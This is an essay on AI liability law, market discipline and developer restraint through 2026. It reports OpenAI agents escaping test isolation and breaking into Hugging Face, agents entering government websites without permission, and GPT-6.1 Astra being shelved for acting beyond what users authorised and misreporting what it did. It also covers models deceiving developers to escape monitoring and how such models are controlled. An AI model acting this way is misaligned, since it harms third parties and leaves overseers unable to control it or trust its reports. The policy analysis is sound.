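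The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used, into a week so it could launch a day before a Google event. They also say OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody stepped in. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards. Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Google had paid about $2.7bn in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. In January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle with the Setzer family and several others for undisclosed amounts.

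Customers sometimes pushed OpenAI the other way. Many users loved GPT-4o for its warmth, which the families' lawyers blamed for drawing in vulnerable people. When OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025, users protested so loudly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI did not retire it for good until February 2026.

### Grok's scandal attracted users

Around Christmas 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI made it easy to edit photos with its chatbot Grok on Musk's social network, X. Users began asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in pictures they had found. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

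The harm was easy to foresee. The previous August, consumer groups had asked US regulators to investigate Grok's "spicy" setting for images and videos. CNN reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had announced they were leaving in the weeks before the scandal.

The scandal did not drive users away. The *New York Times* counted about 300,000 images posted by Grok in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini, and 4.4 million in the next nine. The victims were mostly people whose photos someone else had uploaded, and they could not punish xAI by cancelling a subscription.

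Investors were no stricter. On 6 January 2026, while newspapers around the world were covering the story, xAI announced that it had raised $20bn, more than the $15bn it had sought. The investors had presumably committed their money earlier, but none publicly withdrew. When Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI a month later, it valued xAI at $250bn, up from a reported $230bn, though Musk controlled both companies.

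X responded to governments within days. On 9 January it restricted image generation to paying subscribers, a change that British officials called insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could have led to a fine of 10% of X's worldwide revenue. On 14 January, the day California's attorney general also began investigating, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Reuters journalists tested the new limits later that month by uploading photos of themselves and colleagues. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, sometimes after they had told it the person did not consent.

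A few victims sued, but the first prominent suit came the day after X announced its main restriction. Apple and Google could have pressured xAI much sooner by removing its apps from their stores, as US senators asked, but neither did.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is harder to interpret, because it took several costly precautions while governments, journalists and its own staff were all putting pressure on it:

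| 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| June | The US government asked OpenAI to release its model GPT-5.6 gradually |
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems |
| 18 August | OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
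| 16 November | California sued OpenAI over the July break-in |
| 18 November | OpenAI published new rules for reviewing models |

The US government was putting pressure on OpenAI even before the break-in. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials wanted to approve GPT-5.6's customers one by one because of security concerns.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had meant to keep them isolated, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a third-party platform where developers share AI models. Product liability rarely deals with this kind of disaster, since OpenAI had not released or sold the models to anyone.

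OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's change of course in August to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI paused a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and tightened its agents' network access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety.

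The September pause also followed an incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had disclosed other cases in which its agents exceeded their instructions, for instance by entering government websites without permission. These pauses resemble Cruise's decision to stop its taxis after one dragged a pedestrian, although a regulator had taken away Cruise's permits and none had done so to OpenAI. One pause lasted only about two weeks and the other only eleven days.

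OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company made it before selling the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and accurately telling them what it had done, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. The *Journal*'s article therefore did not force OpenAI to drop the release.

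NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised. But executives were due at the White House the next day, and releasing a more deceptive model would have been embarrassing a few weeks after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown.

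OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back the earlier version, because business customers would soon notice an agent that does things nobody asked for and then misreports them. Tsoy's model predicts that the market will handle this kind of flaw well, because it quickly hurts the people who pay. Holding the version back delayed OpenAI by perhaps a month, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

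Shelving a release does little to prevent another break-in like July's, because those agents were already running inside OpenAI. The rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* matter more here. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Customers can't see any of this, so OpenAI will find it hard to earn their trust by doing it well.

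California's suit came too late to have caused the pauses or the Astra decision. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI published its review rules two days after the suit but must have begun work on them earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued in September that companies should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it.

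Fear of being sued could still have influenced OpenAI from July onwards, because after one break-in a company will struggle to persuade a jury that it could not have foreseen the next. But no public document or statement shows that OpenAI's lawyers pushed for the pauses, while there is direct evidence that its researchers objected to releasing Astra.

Some of OpenAI's safety work also fails the condition that a precaution go beyond what the law requires. In May 2026 the company published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). California requires large developers to publish safety rules and follow them. But it lets each company write its own rules, so a company that adopts strict ones still does so largely by choice.

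### Anthropic acted before an incident

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is the clearest recent case of a developer slowing down for reasons other than an accident of its own. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents".

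Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. The announcement also helped Amodei politically, because it appeared in an essay asking for new laws. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes that essay as the sequel to his September call for a slowdown. Still, a company that only wanted good publicity could have gotten it with a smaller sacrifice.

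Anthropic had also restricted who could use its strongest model. Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, so they could repair important programs first. In November it sold the same underlying model in two forms (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

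Anthropic's restriction of Mythos meets the first two conditions, because the company acted before any known attack using the model and without an order from a regulator. The motive is less clear. The victims of a cyberattack would mostly have no dealings with Anthropic, and the British study of fines found that harm to third parties did no measurable damage to companies' reputations. But a major attack using Claude would get much more publicity than a bank's failure to check for money laundering, and it might well frighten Anthropic's business customers. Restricting the model also cost Anthropic less than keeping it off the market would have, because the company could still sell it to large companies.

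Anthropic's own standards probably explain its restraint more than fear of lawsuits or scandal does. It had finished an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but held it back partly because it did not want to start a race. It gave up the chance to be first when it had few customers and hardly any public reputation to protect.

But those standards have weakened under competition. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this commitment, and that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saw little use in stopping alone while competitors raced ahead. The six-week delay nine months later shows that Anthropic will still sometimes slow down alone, but the company decides for how long.

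### Employees can see what customers can't

AI companies compete fiercely to hire researchers, who know about failed tests and escaped agents long before the public does. A company may therefore hold back a model to keep its staff from leaving or losing confidence in the company. OpenAI may have done this with GPT-6.1 Astra.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In the next two months, OpenAI paused training twice, and the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. The letter probably made these steps easier, although the break-in alone would have been a strong reason to take them.

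Resignations have done less to restrain developers. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, left and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI formed a new safety committee within weeks but kept releasing models rapidly. When a worried researcher leaves, the company also loses someone who would have objected to later launches.

### A lawsuit against slowing down

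Legal risk can also make a company less willing to hold back. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

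US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Good intentions are a weak defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society argued that it had banned engineers from competing on price because cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court rejected the argument, saying in effect that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for safety.

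The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one, because each company may slow down for its own reasons, and a company acting alone does not break this rule. The suit did not stop OpenAI from pausing its training two days later or Anthropic from delaying its next model.

But in both cases a company acted alone. In the racing models described earlier, companies hold back much longer if each is confident that the others will too. A binding promise among rivals would provide that confidence, but it is also what antitrust lawyers would warn against most strongly. So the risk of an antitrust suit discourages a long joint pause more than short pauses like OpenAI's.

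### What investors have punished

The most famous fall in an AI company's share price followed a mistake about astronomy. On 8 February 2023 journalists noticed that an advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell by 7.7%, while the market fell by 1.1%. If Alphabet's shares usually move 1.1 times as much as the market, the abnormal return was

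−7.7% − (1.1 × −1.1%) ≈ −6.5%

or about $90bn. Nobody had been hurt, and the error itself was trivial.

Investors were probably worried mainly about competition. The day before, Microsoft had presented a new version of its search engine Bing with OpenAI's technology built in. Alphabet's shares had risen 4.6% that day, so part of the fall only reversed a gain. If investors thought Google was losing to Microsoft, the lesson for its managers was to catch up, which is nearly the opposite of a warning to be careful.

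In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making images of people after it produced absurd historical pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.4% on 26 February, and the feature stayed off for about six months. Scandal can therefore make a large company withdraw an AI product quickly. But millions of people could see and laugh at this problem, and the feature was only three weeks old when Google withdrew it.

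These two episodes at one company can't provide an average like those in the event studies of recalls and pollution. Most of the worst incidents involved developers with no publicly traded shares at the time, such as xAI during the Grok scandal and OpenAI when the Raines sued.

Most large American companies now warn investors about AI, but these warnings are poor evidence that their engineers are doing anything differently. The Conference Board reported in 2025 that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 index had disclosed a material risk from AI, up from 12% two years earlier. Damage to reputation was the most common concern, mentioned by 38%. Listing a risk in an annual report makes it harder for shareholders to sue if the risk comes true, so lawyers have a reason to include the warning even if engineers change nothing.

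Customers have occasionally reacted faster than investors. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US Defense Department just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US deletions of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled the next day. OpenAI added restrictions on domestic surveillance to its contract within a few days. Customers who care can easily punish a developer, because switching chatbots takes minutes, but there was no comparable customer reaction to the teenagers' deaths.

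### Are established companies more careful?

Dean's explanation for Google's delay suggests that a company becomes more careful as it gains a reputation, and Jovanovic's model of recalls predicts the same. Google and Character.AI fit this pattern well. Google refused to release a chatbot that its engineers had built, and the same engineers built a similar one at Character.AI, a start-up that released it to teenagers.

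Microsoft does not fit this pattern, because it was even more valuable than Google in early 2023 yet released its Bing chatbot first. Within days the chatbot had told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, then relaxed the limit four days later. It could take chances because Bing had only about 3% of the search market, and Microsoft estimated that each extra percentage point of search advertising was worth $2bn a year. Google had earned $162bn from search advertising in 2022 and had far more to lose from an unreliable answer.

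So a company's size matters less than how much of its business the new product could damage. This would also help explain why OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022 as a free "research preview", shelved a model in 2026 over faults that it would once have found after release, with the public's help. It now has large business customers who depend on its agents. But its models can now also break into other companies' computers, and a careful start-up might have made the same decision.

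## Can market discipline be relied on for advanced AI?

A developer's fear of damaging its existing business restrains it less when the people at risk are strangers, when nobody can trace the harm, or when a rival is about to launch. The industries with longer histories differ a good deal on these points:

| | Drugs | Aviation | Self-driving cars | Social media | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
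| Who gets hurt | Patients | Mostly passengers | Drivers, passengers and passers-by | Users, many of them teenagers | Users, businesses and strangers |
| Are the harm and its cause visible? | Often not without a trial | Yes | Yes, the car records them | People dispute the cause | Anywhere from obvious to untraceable |
| Time to a payout | Over 7 years from Merck's first bad trial result | About a year from the first 737 MAX crash to the first settlements | Two weeks to a settlement (Uber), over six years to a verdict (Tesla) | 7 years from Meta's early research on teenage girls | About 2 years from Sewell Setzer's death |
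| Could the company pay? | Usually | Usually, with insurance | The large ones could | Yes | Yes for ordinary harm, no for a catastrophe |
| Value of being first | High, but patents leave room for several winners | Moderate | Companies expected it to be very high | High, because people join their friends | Possibly enormous |
| Must a regulator approve it first? | Yes | Yes, for airliners | Not in the US, apart from some states' permits | No | No US law requires it |

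At its most dangerous, AI has the least favourable answer in almost every row of the table. A developer racing for an enormous prize could harm strangers in a way that is hard to trace, and owe them more than it could pay. Drugs and airliners have some of the same problems, but their makers need approval before they can sell anything. The White House has begun to introduce something similar for AI without a law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill to license advanced models would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

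### Which AI harms can markets handle?

Most AI failures are small, and market discipline should work well for them because they are frequent, easy to trace and borne by the people who pay for the AI. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. The customer knew what had gone wrong and had a record of the conversation. An airline that keeps losing money this way will demand a better chatbot or switch suppliers. A customer whose coding agent deletes their files will do the same.

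Sexualised images of real people are frequent and often traceable, but the victims are mostly not the developer's customers. Grok's users did not leave when the chatbot produced millions of these images, so reputational damage does little to restrain developers. Lawsuits could do more, because each victim has suffered an identifiable harm and a large developer can afford to pay. Liability can also work, though less reliably, when a teenager dies after months of talking to a chatbot. The company has the transcripts, but its lawyers can still dispute why he died.

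Lawsuits are a weaker restraint on catastrophic harm. In the magazine Noema, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10m when they assess regulations, so this harm would exceed $10 trillion. No developer could pay that much in damages, so, as Weil notes, the company would have no financial reason to care whether the disaster got even worse.

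Customers can't see the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, and punishing the developer afterwards would warn its rivals only if they survived. If an AI system had copied itself beyond anyone's control, the damage might be impossible to undo with any amount of money.

Market discipline may still reduce the risk of catastrophe as a by-product. An agent that ignores its instructions annoys customers and is also more likely to cause a disaster, so fixing the problem for customers makes everyone safer. But customers won't pay for a precaution that matters only in a catastrophe. A filter that stops a model from helping to design a virus does nothing for ordinary users, who may notice it only when it blocks a harmless biology question.

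### Wait for the courts, or write rules first?

Some people would leave AI mainly to competition and existing liability law. Their best argument is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Courts judge harms that have already happened, but regulators must predict them, and a rule based on a wrong prediction binds the whole industry. The policy researcher Dean Ball makes this point in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), although he opposes using lawsuits to govern how companies develop the most advanced AI. He notes that some rules based on model size would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were among the most capable of their time.

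Some opponents of early rules also oppose new rights to sue. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy.

The case for waiting is strong when the first harms will be small, because society loses little if courts take a few years to decide who pays for a chatbot's bad advice. The case is much weaker when the first serious failure could kill thousands of people. Competition cannot be counted on to make developers careful in the meantime, since it can also push them to launch early.

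Others want the government to approve powerful models before companies use or release them. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The best argument for their view is the case of thalidomide, which the FDA kept off the US market before it knew that the drug caused birth defects. An approval rule also restrains companies that could never pay for the harm they might cause.

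Approving AI models is difficult because AI has no equivalent of a clinical trial. Nobody knows which tests would prove that a powerful model is safe, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Approval also depends on the regulator's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, under which a government centre called CAISI would oversee testing. It concluded that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. But there are only about five leading US developers, so the task is far smaller than reviewing every new drug.

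An approval rule that covers only releases would also have missed OpenAI's July break-in, because the agents involved were still in testing. The penalty for ignoring the rule also has to be large. A 2025 bill would have banned companies from deploying advanced models without taking part in federal testing, and fined violators at least $1m a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls this enough to hurt even the largest companies, which is hard to believe given that Meta's revenue averaged about $550m a day in 2025. The government would probably need the power to stop the deployment.

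### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that governance of advanced AI should rely mostly on liability. He thinks the main problem is that developers put other people at risk without paying for it, and that liability addresses this directly. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. A developer that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator would know to require.

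According to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, US law falls short in restraining AI companies because victims usually have to prove negligence and courts can rarely award large punitive damages.

Strict liability would deal with the problem of proof. The law already applies it to activities that remain dangerous even when people take care, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that it should also apply to developing the most advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make developers strictly liable if one of their most powerful models kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does at least $1bn of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Businesses that merely use the model would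 be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them.

This would help most with disasters near the bottom of that range, which a large developer could pay for. It does nothing about a developer that can't pay. Shavell showed that such a developer may even take more care under negligence.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes after which compensation is impossible. His main proposal is therefore to make companies pay for a catastrophe in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller, related accident reveals that a company had been running the risk.

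Suppose a developer that could pay at most $20bn is about to release an AI agent:

| | Chance | Harm | Most the developer would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small accident | 10% | $100m | $100m |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $20bn |

expected harm: 10% × $100m + 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1.01bn

expected payment: 10% × $100m + 0.1% × $20bn = $30m

The developer expects to pay for only 3% of the harm. A $300m safety programme that halved both risks would prevent $505m of expected harm but save the developer only $15m, so the developer wouldn't run it.

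Weil's approach adds the part of the catastrophe that the developer would never pay for, $980bn, to the bill for the small accident. Since the accident is 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, the punitive damages are a hundredth of that sum:

0.1% × $980bn ÷ 10% = $9.8bn

The small accident now costs the developer $9.9bn, which raises its total expected payment to $1.01bn, the same as the expected harm. The safety programme saves the developer $505m, so it runs the programme before either accident has happened.

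This works only if the numbers are favourable. If small accidents had only a 2% chance, the same formula would require $49bn, far more than the developer could pay. Unless the court added interest, a payment made six years after the decision would make the programme worth only about $285m to the developer at 10% interest, slightly less than it costs. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* asks researchers to develop ways of doing this, but experts disagree enormously about such risks.

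A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Suppose a $50m patch would remove nine-tenths of the small accidents and none of the catastrophic risk. With punitive damages fixed at $9.8bn, the patch would save the developer about $890m, far more than the safety programme would. Weil acknowledges this danger in a reply to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the damages depend heavily on how far preventing that type of accident also reduces the risk of catastrophe. This is right in principle, but the court would also have to estimate that reduction.

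Judges could not easily adopt the idea under current law. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are 98 times the compensation. Weil also accepts, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), that liability works poorly for dangers that are not preceded by smaller accidents. Courts also cannot reasonably hold a developer liable for speeding up a race in which a rival then causes the disaster.

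### What compulsory insurance would add

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with a minimum that rises as their models gain dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. The requirement addresses both developers' inability to pay damages and the years that lawsuits take.

But the developer in the example would need $9.9bn of cover for the small accident alone, about 20 times the most Trout expects insurers to offer. If the law required only what insurers now sell, most of the risk would remain uninsured. If it required much more, no developer could legally release a powerful model. The law would then be a ban, which some people would welcome, or an approval system run by insurers, who can't yet judge these models. Some states, including California and New York, also generally forbid insurance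 against punitive damages, so a law combining Weil's two proposals would have to change that rule.

The government could sell or guarantee the missing insurance, as it once did for nuclear power. It would then need to charge developers according to their risk, or it would repeat the mistake of the state fuel-tank funds, which did not.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball would move in almost the opposite direction from Weil. Under his plan, a government commission licenses private organisations that publish safety standards and audit AI developers once a year. Developers join voluntarily, and those that are certified cannot be sued in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

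The developer loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also does not cover what the developer does with its own models. In 2025 Ball said he thought OpenAI should be liable if, for example, a model escaped from its tests and defrauded strangers. His plan would therefore not have protected OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face the following year.

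Ball's best argument is that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and nobody sues the phone company when a fraudster makes a call. Intelligence has so many uses that almost any crime could count as a foreseeable misuse of it, and lawyers will sue whichever company has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built partly on a model from Anthropic. If a user of Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, even if the start-up was more to blame. A jury with no expertise might then set the first real safety standards, in whatever case reached trial first.

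The comparison with the phone company is imperfect, however. An AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, while a phone company can't make a telephone that refuses to carry a fraudulent call. The developer can also watch for customers who keep making such requests. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests as a task for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. If the developer can prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else, there is a good economic reason to make it pay for the misuse it fails to prevent.

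Ball's plan also depends on the lawsuits it would replace. If a developer expects misuse claims to cost it $20m a year and certification would cost $50m, it will probably not seek certification. Ball suggests that certification would also help win business customers, but those customers would mostly value protection for themselves, not for strangers.

Developers might also look for the most lenient organisation. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke an organisation's licence, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. But if one organisation had certified most of the industry, officials might hesitate to expose all of those companies to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

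Ball is willing to limit the protection, for instance to incidents with less than $500m of property damage. People could still sue after larger disasters, but not over many of the smaller harms, where lawsuits work best because developers can afford to pay the damages. The plan would then depend almost entirely on the quality of the audits.

ARI rejects the trade altogether, arguing that obeying federal rules should not give a company immunity and that private auditors can never replace the government's authority. Congress has shown interest in the auditing half of Ball's idea. The FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to check large developers' safety plans, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises it for staying flexible as the technology changes. Ball was a fellow of that foundation when he published his plan.

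### Finding out about the danger in time

Courts, customers and insurers can put pressure on a developer only if they learn what its models do. Incident reporting helps them learn this, especially when it covers events in which nobody was hurt. Weil's punitive damages proposal works only if small accidents come to light, and insurers need many records of such accidents to set prices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft federal bill from June 2026 did not count a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as a reportable incident. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July did, if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

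A report can also help someone sue the company that filed it. Aviation partly solved this by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, in return for some protection from penalties. But secrecy may keep information from courts and customers even as it helps regulators learn more, as with the hidden reports on medical devices.

Whistleblower protection helps when a company knows about a danger and stays silent, because employees with a legal right to speak are less likely to lose their careers for it. It can't reveal a danger that nobody in the company has noticed, which is why outside testing matters. A developer that avoids studying a risk for fear of lawsuits gains much less from ignorance if someone else will test for that risk anyway.

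Who picks the tester also matters. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has little reason to choose a strict one, just as managers have little reason to choose a strict insurer for their directors. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release.

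### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue over AI products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data, but it does not compensate businesses.

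In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence easier to prove in cases involving AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it expected no agreement. Claims outside the product rules, such as a business's losses after a cyberattack by an AI agent, therefore still depend on each country's law.

The United States has no federal law on who pays when AI causes harm. Victims rely mainly on state tort law, which has given inconsistent results for software, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) notes in another model bill. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain severe harms, but the governor vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused on transparency and dropped such liability.

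California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law lets the state attorney general fine a developer up to $1m per violation but gives injured people no general right to sue. Two narrower Californian laws from 2025 do more for victims. One lets people sue over certain failures by companion chatbots, and the other stops a company from defending itself by saying that its AI acted autonomously.

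The federal government has tried to override state rules on AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state law. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their July bill would still have stopped states from giving developers new duties related to catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

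By early December the politics had changed, and none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws, Hashim and colleagues report. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as setting minimum standards that states may exceed. Whether federal law overrides state law matters for lawsuits as well as regulation, because most American tort law is state law. The Supreme Court's 2008 decision on medical devices showed that federal rules can also block claims by injured people.

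Members of Congress have proposed very different rules for lawsuits:

| Proposal | What it would change |
| --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Treats AI systems as products and makes developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care |
| RISE Act (2025) | Protects developers from some lawsuits if they disclose how they trained and specified their models |
| CLAIM Act (October 2026) | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers |
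| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties |

VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes the RISE Act as the first bill to combine a shield from lawsuits with this kind of disclosure requirement. The bill offers developers a bargain like Ball's, but they would only have to provide information, not prove that they meet a safety standard. Trahan's CLAIM Act, first reported by Wu in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), takes the opposite approach.

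The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is meant to help the people whom customers and investors protect least. It would clearly suit a case like OpenAI's July break-in, but it seems less suited to one where a user deliberately asks a model to help with an attack. The rule also can't make a developer pay more than the developer has, so for the largest disasters the bill relies on testing and on the Commerce Secretary's power to block a model. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.
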